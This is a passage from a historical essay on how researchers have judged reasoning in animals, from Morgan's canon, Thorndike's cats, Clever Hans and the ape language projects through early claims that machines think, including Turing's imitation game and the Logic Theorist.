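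Then a letter from a friend, T. Mann Jones, led Morgan to experiment. Morgan had written, relying on earlier research, that chicks hatch with their pecking skills complete. He raised some in his study and found that they had to practise seizing food and learned by tasting which caterpillars were nasty. He also watched his dog Tony learn, by trial and error, to open a gate by lifting the latch with his head. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might think that Tony understood latches. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich conclude that the canon was above all a demand for this kind of research, which follows a skill from its beginning.

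Radick sees Morgan as a steady sceptic throughout the 1880s, and discounts Romanes's statement that Morgan had changed his mind because Romanes was an interested party. But Morgan defined instinct and intelligence purely by behaviour in 1886, and brought consciousness into his definitions in 1890, so Fitzpatrick and Goodrich have the better evidence on this point. Radick better explains why Morgan doubted animal reason in the first place and why he suddenly became uncertain in 1893. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich allow that Radick may also be right about why Morgan changed the argument for his rule.

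### The canon and simplicity

Many psychologists have read the canon as a rule of parsimony, under which people should choose the simplest explanation. Thomas traces much of the confusion to Edwin Boring's widely read history of psychology, first published in 1929. Morgan had already rejected that reading. He admitted that reason was often the simpler explanation of what an animal did, but wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". A single earthquake would be a simpler explanation of the Grand Canyon than ages of erosion by a river, but it would be wrong. Similarly, the claim that Tony understood the latch is simpler than the true account, which involves many failed attempts.

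Morgan was less clear about what to conclude when both explanations fit. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich found passages in which he only declined to assume a higher faculty, and another in which he said that the canon made it imperative to accept the lower explanation. His argument from evolution supports only the weaker rule. If a species may not have evolved reason, nobody should assume that it has, but this does not show that the species lacks reason. Morgan also gave no evidence that evolution can reshape minds as freely as this argument assumes, and if it can, it might have given animals abilities that no psychologist would think to look for.

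Morgan had a better answer to the complaint that he was less generous to animals than to his neighbours. People already know that their neighbours have both higher and lower faculties, so they may reasonably consider either, but whether animals had higher faculties was the point in dispute. Still, a researcher who always accepts the lower explanation may never look for evidence for the higher one. Steward (2018), in *Morgan's Canon*, argues that psychologists have stretched the rule beyond its original purpose and interpret animals too mechanically as a result.

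### Thorndike's puzzle boxes

Morgan lectured at Harvard in 1896, and soon afterwards a student there, Edward Thorndike, began experiments on animal learning. He published them in 1898 and again in *Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911). He complained that existing books gave "a eulogy of animals" instead of a psychology. Even an honest collection of animal stories would mislead, because nobody writes to a scientific magazine about the hundreds of times dogs get lost, but if one finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers, the story goes everywhere.

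Thorndike put a hungry cat in a wooden box about 20 inches long, with food in sight outside. The cat could open the door by a simple act such as pulling a loop or turning a button. He timed each escape and repeated the trial until the cat got out quickly every time. At first, most cats clawed, bit and squeezed at everything until they happened to work the mechanism.

Thorndike's cat 12 took 160 seconds to escape from the box with a loop at the front on its first trial. Its next five times were 30, 90, 60, 15 and 28 seconds, and its average time fell over 24 trials.

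| Trials | Average escape time |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | 64 seconds |
| 7–12 | 20 seconds |
| 13–18 | 10 seconds |
| 19–24 | 7 seconds |

Thorndike argued that if a cat worked out what the loop did, it would pull the loop promptly from then on, so its times would drop suddenly and stay low. A gradual fall suggested that the cat had not worked this out. He thought the pleasure of getting out "stamped in" the successful movement a little more each time, while the useless movements died away. Results from one of his boxes support this explanation. He opened the door whenever the cat licked or scratched itself, and the cats learned to lick themselves even though licking has no intelligible connection with a door.

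The gradual curves are good evidence that most of these cats did not reason their way out. But some curves fell steeply, and Thorndike attributed these to associations that were easy to form. He wrote that in the extreme case a single success would make the association permanent, and the cats came close to this in two of the boxes. He allowed that an animal that learned much faster than his cats might have a different order of intelligence, but he did not say how much faster. A sudden improvement could therefore count as either reasoning or easy association, and anyone who chose association would be relying on Morgan's canon as well as the curve.

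Morgan agreed that the curves showed no sign of reasoning, but he doubted that the boxes gave a cat much chance to reason. In some, the string passed out of sight and the bolt was hidden. He suggested that a starving kitten in a cramped box was more likely to hiss than to act rationally. Thorndike had measured the cats' performance when hungry and confined, which may not have reflected their competence. A person shut in with a hidden mechanism might also begin by pulling at whatever was loose.

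### Clever Hans

Thorndike thought it an advantage of his method that the observer could not influence the animal. Psychologists soon had a famous example of the danger of such influence in Hans, a horse in Berlin. His owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had spent years teaching him to count, calculate and read, and Hans answered by tapping a hoof. He answered strangers as well as von Osten, and a commission that examined him in 1904 found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested him further and published the results in 1907.

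Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When he showed Hans number cards, Hans tapped the right number 98 per cent of the time if the questioner had seen the card and 8 per cent if the questioner had not. For addition, two men each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so that neither knew the total, and Hans nearly always got it wrong. He also usually failed when blinkers kept him from seeing the questioner.

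Pfungst then watched the questioners. After asking a question, they leaned forward slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the horse reached the number they expected, they raised their heads very slightly without noticing, and he stopped. Pfungst could start and stop the tapping by making these movements on purpose, without asking anything. He later played the horse, tapping while other people concentrated on a number, and most of them gave him the same signals.

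In this early perturbation test, Pfungst kept the card and the correct answer the same but changed what the questioner knew, and the horse's success disappeared. The result did not depend on a strict definition of reasoning, because Hans failed even under the outcome definition when the people around him did not know the answer. It did not depend on Morgan's canon either, because the rival explanations predicted different results and Pfungst tested those predictions. Pfungst showed only that Hans's tapping was no evidence that he could count, which left open whether horses can count. Hans had still learned an impressive skill, reading human movements too small for the commission to notice.

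### Watson drops the question

Experiments like Thorndike's spread through American psychology departments, and Johnston notes that the study of animal learning there became the forerunner of behaviourism. Researchers were still expected to say what their animals might be experiencing. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It* (1913), John B. Watson proposed that they stop. He wanted psychology to be an objective science that aimed to predict and control behaviour in both humans and animals. Psychologists would describe stimuli, responses and habits without using words such as "consciousness" and "mind".

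Watson had made his name with research on rats, and the proposal suited people who experimented on animals. While psychology was the science of consciousness, they had to justify their experiments by guessing at what a rat felt. Redefining it as the science of behaviour would make a rat in a maze as proper a subject as a student in a laboratory. Watson also objected on scientific grounds that psychologists who relied on introspection contradicted one another. Each side tended to blame the other's observers for being badly trained, which left no way to settle who was right.

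Morgan had given similar advice in 1886, telling researchers to study animals' habits and not their motives, but he later abandoned it. His later method required psychologists to interpret behaviour by comparison with their own minds, which Watson wanted to forbid. Watson applied his rule to humans too, suggesting that human thinking might consist largely of faint muscular movements, especially those of speech, and would therefore be a kind of behaviour. A psychologist who followed him could ask how many trials a rat needed to learn a maze, or a student to learn a list of words, but had no reason to ask whether either had reasoned.

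## Apes, tools and sign language, 1913–2008

In 1913, the year Watson told psychologists to stop asking about animals' minds, Wolfgang Köhler arrived at a Prussian research station on Tenerife and set out to learn whether chimpanzees were intelligent. He published his results in German in 1917 and in English as *The Mentality of Apes* (Köhler, 1925). Lloyd Morgan had complained that Thorndike's cats could not see how the bolts on their boxes worked. Köhler instead put everything a chimpanzee needed in plain view and blocked only the direct route to the food.

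In January 1914 Wolfgang Köhler shut six young chimpanzees in a room with fruit nailed to the roof, out of reach, and a wooden box on the floor. All six jumped for the fruit. One of them, Sultan, soon gave up and paced about. Then he stopped in front of the box, tipped it towards the fruit, climbed on and leapt. He bit into the fruit a few seconds after he had stopped at the box.

Köhler counted this as insight. His criterion was a complete solution that fit the whole layout of the situation, usually carried out as one smooth action after a pause. A solution reached by chance, he argued, would be a string of unrelated movements that happened to work. He saw the chimpanzees do this when they stacked boxes. They understood that a second box should go higher but had little idea how to balance it, so they fumbled until it stayed up.

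Some of the chimpanzees' mistakes were also evidence that they weren't acting by chance. A chimpanzee named Rana, who liked to climb up a pole and jump from it, once held two short sticks end to end. They looked like one long stick but were useless for jumping. The mistake makes sense if Rana wanted a longer pole, and it is hard to see how she could have learned it from past success.

Other episodes fit less well. Koko, who was about three, used a box to reach some fruit and then could not properly do it again for nineteen days, during which he stared at the box, kicked it and flung it about. If he had understood why the box helped, he should not have lost the idea so easily. Sultan's most famous achievement, fitting one bamboo tube into another to make a longer stick, began by accident. He had failed for over an hour, even after Köhler put a finger into the open end of a tube as a hint.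 Later, while playing with the tubes, he happened to line them up, pushed one into the other and ran straight to the bars to rake in a banana. Köhler thought the accident mattered less than the fact that Sultan knew at once what to do with the result.

Psychologists who preferred an associative explanation asked what the chimpanzees had learned before the tests. In 1945 Herbert Birch reported on a group of young chimpanzees with little experience of sticks. Most failed to rake in food with a stick, but they succeeded easily after three days of playing with sticks. In 1984 Robert Epstein and colleagues taught pigeons to push a box towards a spot on the floor and, separately, to climb on a box and peck a toy banana. When they hung the banana out of reach, the pigeons looked back and forth between the banana and the box, then pushed the box underneath, climbed up and pecked.

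The pigeons had met Köhler's criterion, including the pause, by combining two habits that experimenters had taught them. Sudden success is therefore not a reliable test of insight. But Epstein did not show that Sultan lacked insight, and people also solve new problems by combining things they have practised. The critics asked what the animal already knew instead of how its solution looked, which was an improvement because experimenters can control an animal's history.

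### Tools and the definition of man

In the autumn of 1960, Jane Goodall saw wild chimpanzees at Gombe, in what is now Tanzania, poke stems into termite mounds and eat the insects that clung on. Sometimes they first stripped the leaves from a twig, which meant they were making a tool. Anthropologists then commonly defined man as the tool-maker. Louis Leakey, the palaeontologist who had sent Goodall to study the chimpanzees, replied that people must now redefine "tool", redefine "man" or accept chimpanzees as human. The answer mattered to his own work because he relied on stone tools to decide which fossils were human.

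Sultan had already made a tool in captivity by joining two sticks, which contradicted the definition of humans as the only toolmakers. Goodall showed that chimpanzees also make tools without an experimenter to set the problem. Some people later narrowed the definition of humans to animals that use one tool to make another, which was a retreat unless they could explain why the extra step matters. Tool-making was never a good criterion of reasoning, because an animal can learn by trial and error that a bare twig catches more termites than a leafy one.

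Psychologists did ask a more exact question, which was whether animals understand why their tools work. *Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) describes a test in which an animal uses a stick to push food out of a clear tube. The tube has a hole halfway along, and food pushed over it falls into a cup and is lost. One of four capuchin monkeys learned, after about 90 trials, to push the food away from the hole. When the experimenters turned the tube over so that the hole was on top and harmless, the monkey still avoided it. Three of seven chimpanzees learned the first version as adults, and none treated the harmless hole differently.

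In this perturbation test the animals seem to have learned a rule about holes without learning that things fall. But an animal that understood falling might also avoid a harmless hole, since doing so has no disadvantage. Adult humans tend to avoid it too, so counting this behaviour against the animals judges them by an inflated picture of human performance, a practice the philosopher Cameron Buckner criticises.

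### Washoe and Nim

Müller had argued that language separated humans from animals, and early attempts to teach chimpanzees to speak had failed. In 1966 the psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner tried signs instead. They raised an infant chimpanzee, Washoe, among people who used signs from American Sign Language, and she learned more than a hundred. Other researchers taught apes to use plastic chips or a keyboard. Francine Patterson, who taught signs to a gorilla named Koko, announced that language was no longer "the exclusive domain of man".

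Washoe also combined signs. When she saw a swan and was asked what it was, she signed "water" and then "bird". The Gardners sorted 78 per cent of her two-sign combinations into categories like those psychologists used for young children's two-word utterances. They thought their most significant results were comparisons with children, for example in the use of word order.

The claim about order led the psychologist Herbert Terrace to run his own project with a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky after the linguist Noam Chomsky. In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979) distinguished two levels of language, words and sentences. A speaker can learn words one at a time but needs a grammar to make new sentences. The Gardners could not show that Washoe had a grammar, because with minor exceptions they had not recorded the order of her signs. They had counted "more tickle"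 and "tickle more" as the same.

From the age of two weeks, Nim lived with human carers who signed to him, and he later had lessons in a classroom at Columbia University. His teachers recorded his signs by whispering them into a cassette recorder. By the end of the project, when he was nearly four, he had learned 125 signs.

Between his 18th and 35th months the teachers recorded 19,203 combinations of two or more signs, of 5,235 different kinds. At first these looked grammatical. Nim put "more" before another sign 974 times and after it 124 times. He put verbs such as "tickle" before "me" or "Nim" 788 times and after them 158 times. He might simply have liked to sign some things first and others second, whatever he combined them with. In that case, the frequency of any pair should be roughly

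$$P(A\,B) = P_1(A) \times P_2(B)$$

where $P_1(A)$ is how often signs of type $A$ come first and $P_2(B)$ how often signs of type $B$ come second. The correlation between these predictions and what Nim did was almost zero, at 0.0036, so separate habits of position could not explain the pattern. Terrace was inclined to believe that Nim was making primitive sentences. According to *Apes and Human Language*, he began to doubt it only after Nim had gone back to Oklahoma and the detailed analysis was under way.

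One reason for doubt was the length of Nim's utterances. As children learn to talk, their utterances grow longer and carry more information. Nim's vocabulary roughly tripled in his last 19 months on the project, but his average utterance stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 signs. When he signed at length, he mostly repeated himself. His most common three-sign combination was "play me Nim", and his most common four-sign combination was "eat drink eat drink". His longest utterance, a 16-sign request for an orange, used only five different signs.

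The other reason came from three and a half hours of videotape. Of the utterances Nim made directly after a teacher's, 39 per cent contained only signs the teacher had just used. Among children at a similar stage, the figure was 18 per cent. Children also built on an adult's utterances about three times as often as Nim did. In about 70 per cent of the utterances examined, Nim was signing at the same time as his teacher, usually because he had interrupted. Neither the teachers nor the fluent signers who watched him had noticed how much he depended on the teachers, just as Clever Hans's questioners had not noticed their own movements.

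Terrace and colleagues then looked at films of Washoe. In the longer one, a teacher had prompted her or signed something similar before each of her 35 combinations. When she signed "baby in my drink", seemingly to describe a doll in a cup, the teacher had been pointing to the doll and then the cup. When she signed "water bird" for a swan, she might have been naming the water and then the bird. To show that she meant a bird that lives on water, the Gardners would have needed many such pairs in a consistent order.

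Defenders of the ape projects replied that Nim was a poor example. He had about 60 temporary teachers in less than four years, few of them fluent, and much of his signing took place in drills. In 1989 Chris O'Sullivan and Carey Yeager reported that Nim signed spontaneously more often when people chatted with him than when they drilled him. The objection was fair, since Terrace had measured Nim's performance under one kind of teaching, and another might have revealed more competence. The films were also short and edited, as Terrace and colleagues acknowledged. But the Gardners had claimed that an ape could form sentences, and more spontaneous signing in relaxed conversation does not by itself show that.

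Studies of comprehension provided a better reply. In 1993 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues reported that Kanzi, a bonobo who had picked up symbols by watching people teach his mother, correctly carried out 72 per cent of 660 spoken requests, compared with 66 per cent for a two-year-old girl. Terrace and colleagues had already warned that an animal can often work out a request from its individual words and the situation. For example, someone who hears "keys" and "refrigerator" has few sensible options. But some of the requests did depend on word order, and Kanzi did well enough on these to suggest that he had some grasp of it, though still far from a whole grammar.

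The definition of language had thus moved from using symbols to using grammar. Chomsky had put grammar at the centre of language in 1957, nine years before the Gardners began, and the Gardners themselves had appealed to word order, so the new criterion was not invented to exclude Washoe. A later change, to what counted as a word, is harder to defend. In 1979 Terrace and colleagues accepted that apes could learn vocabularies of symbols, although they thought the apes used them mainly to get rewards. In *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language*, Terrace later concluded that chimpanzees "can't even learn words", because they name things only when asking for something, although the records of Nim had not changed. He argued that infants who only made demands would never learn language. Researchers can also check his claim about chimpanzees by looking for apes that comment on things they do not want.

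### What chimpanzees know about minds

David Premack taught a chimpanzee named Sarah to use plastic symbols and later studied what she knew about other minds. Premack and Woodruff (1978) said an individual has a "theory of mind" if it attributes mental states, such as wanting or knowing, to itself and others. They called this a theory because people can't see such states but use them to predict what others will do.

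Premack and Woodruff showed a chimpanzee named Sarah short films of a man trying to get bananas that were out of reach, a problem similar to those in Köhler's experiments. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. The trainer left the room while she chose so he could not give the answer away. She was right 21 times out of 24, and all her mistakes were on a problem that required the man to unload cement blocks from a box. Premack and Woodruff proposed that she understood what the man wanted.

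She could not have been matching objects, because the same ones appeared in every film. But she might have been completing familiar sequences of events, or choosing what she would have done herself. To test the last idea, Premack and Woodruff used films of two men, Keith, her favourite trainer, and "Bill", whom she did not seem to like. She chose the good outcome all eight times for Keith but only two times out of eight for Bill. She often chose a mishap for Bill, such as falling over the box. So she was not simply picking what she would do. But if she was picking what she wanted to happen to Bill, she was not predicting what he would do, and her choices are weaker evidence that she understood his mind. Premack and Woodruff admitted that they could not decide between the explanations from their first experiment.

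The same difficulty affects much of the later work. Scrub jays hide food, and if another bird was watching, they often move it later. A jay may think that the other bird knows where the food is, or it may follow a rule of moving food that a competitor has faced. An animal can learn what another knows only from things it can observe, such as where the other was looking. Whenever a researcher says that an animal used where another looked to infer what it knew, and then used that knowledge to predict what it would do, a critic can say that the animal made the prediction directly from where the other looked.

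The primatologist Frans de Waal argued that if chimpanzees behave as humans do, it is simplest to assume that similar mental processes are at work. *The Modern Role of Morgan's Canon in Comparative Psychology* (Karin-D'Arcy, 2005) replied that the shared processes might be the basic ones, in which case humans are acting like apes and not the reverse. *Chimpanzee minds* sets out a version of this idea, the "reinterpretation hypothesis", which holds that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees could already sort and predict behaviour, and that humans later added a system for describing the same behaviour in mental terms. If so, similar behaviour in the two species reveals little about whether chimpanzees think about minds.

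In *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, Heyes (1998) found that twenty years of research on the question had made no substantial progress. Ten years later, Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded from several kinds of experiment that chimpanzees understand others' goals, perceptions and knowledge, but they found no evidence that chimpanzees understand false beliefs. Testing for false belief is useful because it separates what another individual thinks from what is true, so this change of criterion made the question more exact. Philosophers had proposed the test in their comments on Premack and Woodruff's paper, long before any ape came close to passing it.

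Apes have since passed a version of it. Discover Wildlife reports an experiment led by Fumihiro Kano, published in 2019, in which apes expected a man to search for an object where he had last seen it, although they knew it was no longer there. The design also addressed the problem of behavioural rules. The apes first tried out a barrier that looked solid from a distance. For some it was solid, while others found they could see through it up close. All of them then watched the same scene, in which someone moved the object while the man was behind the barrier. Only the apes that had met the solid barrier looked towards the old location. Since the man behaved the same way for both groups, a rule about his behaviour alone cannot explain the difference. Heyes had suggested a similar test in 1998, so sceptics can't easily call it irrelevant. However, the experiment measured only where the apes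 looked, and it does not show how widely they can use what they know.

### Relations between relations

Penn and colleagues thought that the separate disputes about tools, language and minds had the same answer. Animals can learn about relations they perceive, such as one object being next to another. They argued that only humans reason about higher-order relations (relations between relations) when the things involved look nothing alike. For example, even preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse.

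Their argument is easiest to follow in a matching task. An experimenter shows an animal a pair of identical items, AA, and offers a choice between BB and CD. The right answer is BB, because its items are also identical. If the first pair is EF, the right answer is GH rather than JJ. None of the original items reappear in the choices, so the animal seems to have to compare one relation with another. Premack had called the task an implicit form of analogy, and chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla had passed it.

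Penn and colleagues replied that an animal could pass by judging how varied each display looks and matching low variety with low variety. One measure of variety is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the display taken up by items of kind $i$. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0, and sixteen different ones have an entropy of 4. With only two icons, an identical pair still scores 0 but a different pair scores only 1. An animal that relies on variety should therefore have trouble recognising two different icons as "different", but no new trouble with two identical ones.

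Two baboons had learned the task with sixteen icons. When the experimenters cut the number to two, the baboons' score on "different" trials fell to chance, while their score on "same" trials did not change. The cut hardly affected two humans. This is good evidence that the baboons were responding to variety, because that explanation predicted which trials they would fail. It is less convincing for apes that pass with two items. Two identical items also have no variety, so the task can't show whether an ape has noticed the sameness or the lack of variety.

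Penn and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, arguing that an animal with a general idea of sameness should recognise it in a new form. Baboons that had learned to judge whether objects looked the same needed an average of 14,576 more trials to judge whether two objects belonged to the same category, food or not food. The best evidence for true analogy came from the chimpanzee Sarah, who had apparently judged that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. No one had repeated that result, and later tests with shapes suggested that she was counting how many features had changed rather than noticing which ones.

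After apes had passed a test that many psychologists accepted, critics said that it had never tested the right thing. They explained how an animal could pass without analogy, and the baboons' errors supported them. They also did not invent their criterion in response to the apes' success, since Holyoak had studied human analogy for decades. He and his colleagues did draw the line inside his own specialty, as the philologist Müller had done with language, but they disagreed with Müller about language itself. A man whose brain damage left him unable to produce or understand sentences could still manage his family's finances and pass tests of causal reasoning and theory of mind. However, he had learned language before he lost it, so his case does not show that people could have acquired these abilities without it.

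The journal printed replies alongside the article. Suddendorf (2008) argued that the gap looks so wide because all the closely related hominids are extinct, and that it was premature to trace it to one trait. Extinction may explain why no living species fills the gap, but not what the gap consists of. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, objected that nobody yet knew which early experiences lead human children to relational thought, and that animals given the same experiences might get further. Penn and colleagues could point to decades of symbol training that had not produced analogies, but the trainers had been trying to teach language and may have left out the experiences children need. Until someone identifies those experiences and gives them to an ape, researchers cannot tell from a failed test whether the ape is unable to reason about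 higher-order relations or has never had the chance to learn.

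## The first claims that machines think, and their critics, 1947–1976

In a London lecture in June 1949, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet or compose a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and not by putting symbols together by chance. The machine would also have to know that it had written the work.

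When the first electronic computers began to run, newspapers called them "electronic brains". Alan Turing, the mathematician who had worked out the theory of a general-purpose computer in 1936, encouraged the comparison. In 1947 he told the London Mathematical Society that he wanted a machine that could learn from experience. He later told *The Times* that Jefferson's test was a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a machine's sonnet.

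Turing and Jefferson both worked at the University of Manchester, where they argued face to face that October. In *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the surviving notes of the seminar, Turing describes a machine that reaches a contradiction and goes back to find what led to it. Jefferson asked whether human beings do this. Turing replied that mathematicians do, which drew a murmur about whether mathematicians were human beings.

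The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued at the same seminar that people can specify a machine completely but not a mind. Turing replied that the mind only seems unspecifiable because nobody has specified it yet. He thought nobody could work out the program of even quite a simple machine from outside. He later wrote a small program that made the Manchester computer answer one sixteen-figure number with another, and defied anyone to predict its replies.

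### The imitation game

Turing (1950) gave his full answer in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He began with the question "Can machines think?" but refused to settle it by studying how people use the words, since that would require something like a Gallup poll. Ordinary usage also went against his view. Gonçalves (2024) points out in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* that the Oxford dictionary of the time applied the word "machine" to people who act from habit or obedience to a rule, without intelligence. Prony had described his human computers in much the same way.

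Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Typing hides appearance and voice, so the machine is not penalized for lacking a human body. Turing admitted that a machine might think so differently from people that it would fail, but he thought this objection would not matter if a machine did well.

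Turing had earlier preferred chess as a test. According to Gonçalves, he changed to conversation because of his critics. Polanyi dismissed chess because people can state its rules, and Jefferson, quoting Descartes on parrots, held that language separates humans from other animals. Turing marked the Descartes passage in pencil in his copy of Jefferson's lecture. If Gonçalves is right, the sceptics had chosen the ability themselves, long before any machine had it, and could not fairly call it irrelevant later.

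Turing replied that Jefferson could not apply his demand for felt emotion to people either, because nobody can feel another person's thoughts. Someone who accepted no other evidence would have to doubt that anyone else thinks. Turing wrote that people avoid this through "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He also pointed out that examiners use conversation to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it by rote, and he imagined a machine defending its sonnet in such an examination. The examiner asks why it did not compare someone to a winter's day, and the machine says that nobody wants that comparison. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine answers that the phrase means a typical one.

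This reply works well for understanding, because a machine that had only stored a poem could not answer the follow-up questions, but it is weaker for feeling. Jefferson could have said that he had reason to credit other people with feelings because their brains were like his own, and that this reason did not extend to a computer. The philosopher Mays (1952) argued similarly in *Can Machines Think* that if a machine announced that it enjoyed strawberries and cream, we would refuse to credit it with private experience and might suppose that there was a gramophone record inside. Turing thought the examination ruled out the gramophone record, but it could not show whether the machine enjoyed anything.

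The physicist Douglas Hartree had recently revived Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. Turing answered that computers often surprised him, though he expected critics to credit the surprise to his own mind. His better argument was that people think machines can't surprise them because they assume that anyone who knows a fact knows all its consequences at once. If that were true, working out consequences would be worthless.

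Alan Turing's best answer to the objection that machines only follow orders was to propose a machine that learns. He suggested writing a simple program like a child's mind and then educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. The teacher would be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine, so it would be strange to say that it did only what the teacher knew how to order it to do.

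Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about $10^9$ binary digits would play the game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. He also predicted that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This second prediction was about public opinion, although he had refused to define thinking by a poll.

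Gonçalves reads the second prediction as the first one in everyday language, but one could come true without the other. In *OK computer*, Schaffer treats the second as historical sociology and cites the critic Hugh Kenner's remark that people might grow more machine-like. The interrogator would then find the game harder even if machines did not improve. In *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Gonçalves (2025) holds that language models can now pass, after more than seventy years instead of fifty. Yet Kambhampati still contradicts Bubeck, so success in conversation has not settled how people use the word.

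### Naming a field

Others were already claiming more than Turing did. In *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* (1949), the computing enthusiast Edmund Berkeley called any machine a mechanical brain if it handled information, moved it from one part to another and had flexible control over the order of its operations. This included every computer and a device that readers could build at home from relays and two light bulbs. In *Conjoined Twins*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that artificial intelligence began as a retreat from this idea. Before any sceptic made them narrow the definition, its founders held that only certain activities that were hard to program, such as learning and using language, should count as thought.

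The term "artificial intelligence" appeared in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for money to bring ten men together for two months. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it, and speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. Their working definition was close to Turing's, since they wanted to make a machine behave in ways people would call intelligent in a human. But two of them, John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, saw a weakness in any such definition, because a machine might pass Turing's test by looking up its replies in a "suitable dictionary", much as the printed table answers questions about pencil packs.

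McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" with a rival field, cybernetics, in mind. Cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener had made famous, studied how animals and machines steer themselves towards goals by feedback. SysCoI's *John McCarthy and the 'AI' schism from 'cybernetics'* (2024) quotes a later book review in which McCarthy said he wanted to escape association with it. He thought its concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he did not want to accept Wiener as a guru or have to argue with him.

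Haigh calls the name "artificial intelligence" a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions used to tie their work to lofty goals, win support and strengthen their position in the new discipline of computer science. The brand succeeded in the long run. Four of the first eleven winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, came from AI, and those four founded the three leading American laboratories. The field's leaders also excluded topics they had inherited from cybernetics, including most work on artificial neural networks. Defenders of that work fought back in a dispute over the perceptron, a simple neural network.

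It is less clear how much money the name itself brought in. According to *Dartmouth workshop*, an official at the Rockefeller Foundation doubted that the foundation would pay for such a visionary project, and it gave $7,500, a little over half of what the proposers wanted. *An introduction to the history of AI* notes that early AI received substantial American defence funding, often through bodies such as the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. Two of the best-supported researchers, Allen Newell of RAND and Herbert Simon of what is now Carnegie Mellon University, disliked the name and for years called their work "complex information processing". They also brought to Dartmouth a program that could prove theorems, which none of the other participants had.

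### The Logic Theorist

In January 1956 Simon told his students, "Over Christmas, Al Newell and I invented a thinking machine." The machine was the Logic Theorist, a program that he and Newell had so far simulated only on paper. They and the programmer Cliff Shaw soon had it running on a RAND computer. It was designed to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic.

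One early theorem states that if a statement implies its own falsehood, it is false:

$$(p \to \neg p) \to \neg p$$

Here $\to$ means "implies" and $\neg$ means "not". The program first looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem that it could turn into this one by substitution. One axiom is $(A \lor A) \to A$, where $\lor$ means "or". Replacing $A$ with $\neg p$ gives

$$(\neg p \lor \neg p) \to \neg p$$

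*Principia* defines $p \to q$ as $\neg p \lor q$, so the part in brackets is another way of writing $p \to \neg p$, and the proof is complete.

When substitution failed, the program worked backwards. To prove $B$, it looked for a known theorem of the form $A \to B$ and then tried to prove $A$. To prove that $a$ implies $c$, it looked for a theorem that $a$ implies some $b$ and tried to prove that $b$ implies $c$. Each new problem could lead to several more, so the search grew quickly. The program kept it manageable with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but can miss a proof. For example, it ignored known theorems whose structure differed too much from that of the theorem it was trying to prove.

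The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*, and one of its proofs was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's. Simon later wrote that with this program he and Newell had solved the mind-body problem by showing how a system made of matter could have the properties of mind. In a lecture published in 1958, they said that there were now machines that think, learn and create. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem.

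The program did more than Jevons's logical piano because it had to choose which steps to try. Venn had allowed that a machine could combine statements, but a person needs judgement to choose useful combinations. Russell wrote to Simon that he was quite willing to believe that machinery could do everything in deductive logic. People could respond, as they had with calculation, by deciding that deduction had always been mechanical.

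Newell and Simon's claim depended on how their program found proofs as well as how many it found. In 1959 the logician Hao Wang ran a program that proved every theorem in *Principia*'s opening chapters on the logic of whole statements, more than two hundred in all, in a few minutes of computing time. It followed a systematic procedure plainly unlike human thought. If only getting proofs mattered, Wang's program would have been the better reasoner. Newell and Simon could answer that theirs worked more as people do, by setting subgoals and searching selectively. This was a process definition, and it would explain why, as Haigh reports, Simon believed that a computer was thinking when it proved a theorem but not when it processed a payroll.

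Newell and Simon therefore needed evidence that people search in this way. The number of theorems proved was not such evidence, and they later compared their programs with recordings of students thinking aloud as they worked on logic problems. This was a sensible test, but even a close match would be evidence only about puzzles of that kind. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, was supposed to be much broader, but Haigh judges that the same methods gave disappointing results when Newell and Simon extended them to other situations.

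### Dreyfus and the chess program

In 1965 RAND hired Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, to assess this work. He called his report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Dreyfus was suggesting that AI, like the alchemy that Gieryn's school administrators kept out of the curriculum, did not count as science. Simon resented seeing RAND's name on the report, and Dreyfus recalled that colleagues in AI did not dare be seen having lunch with him.

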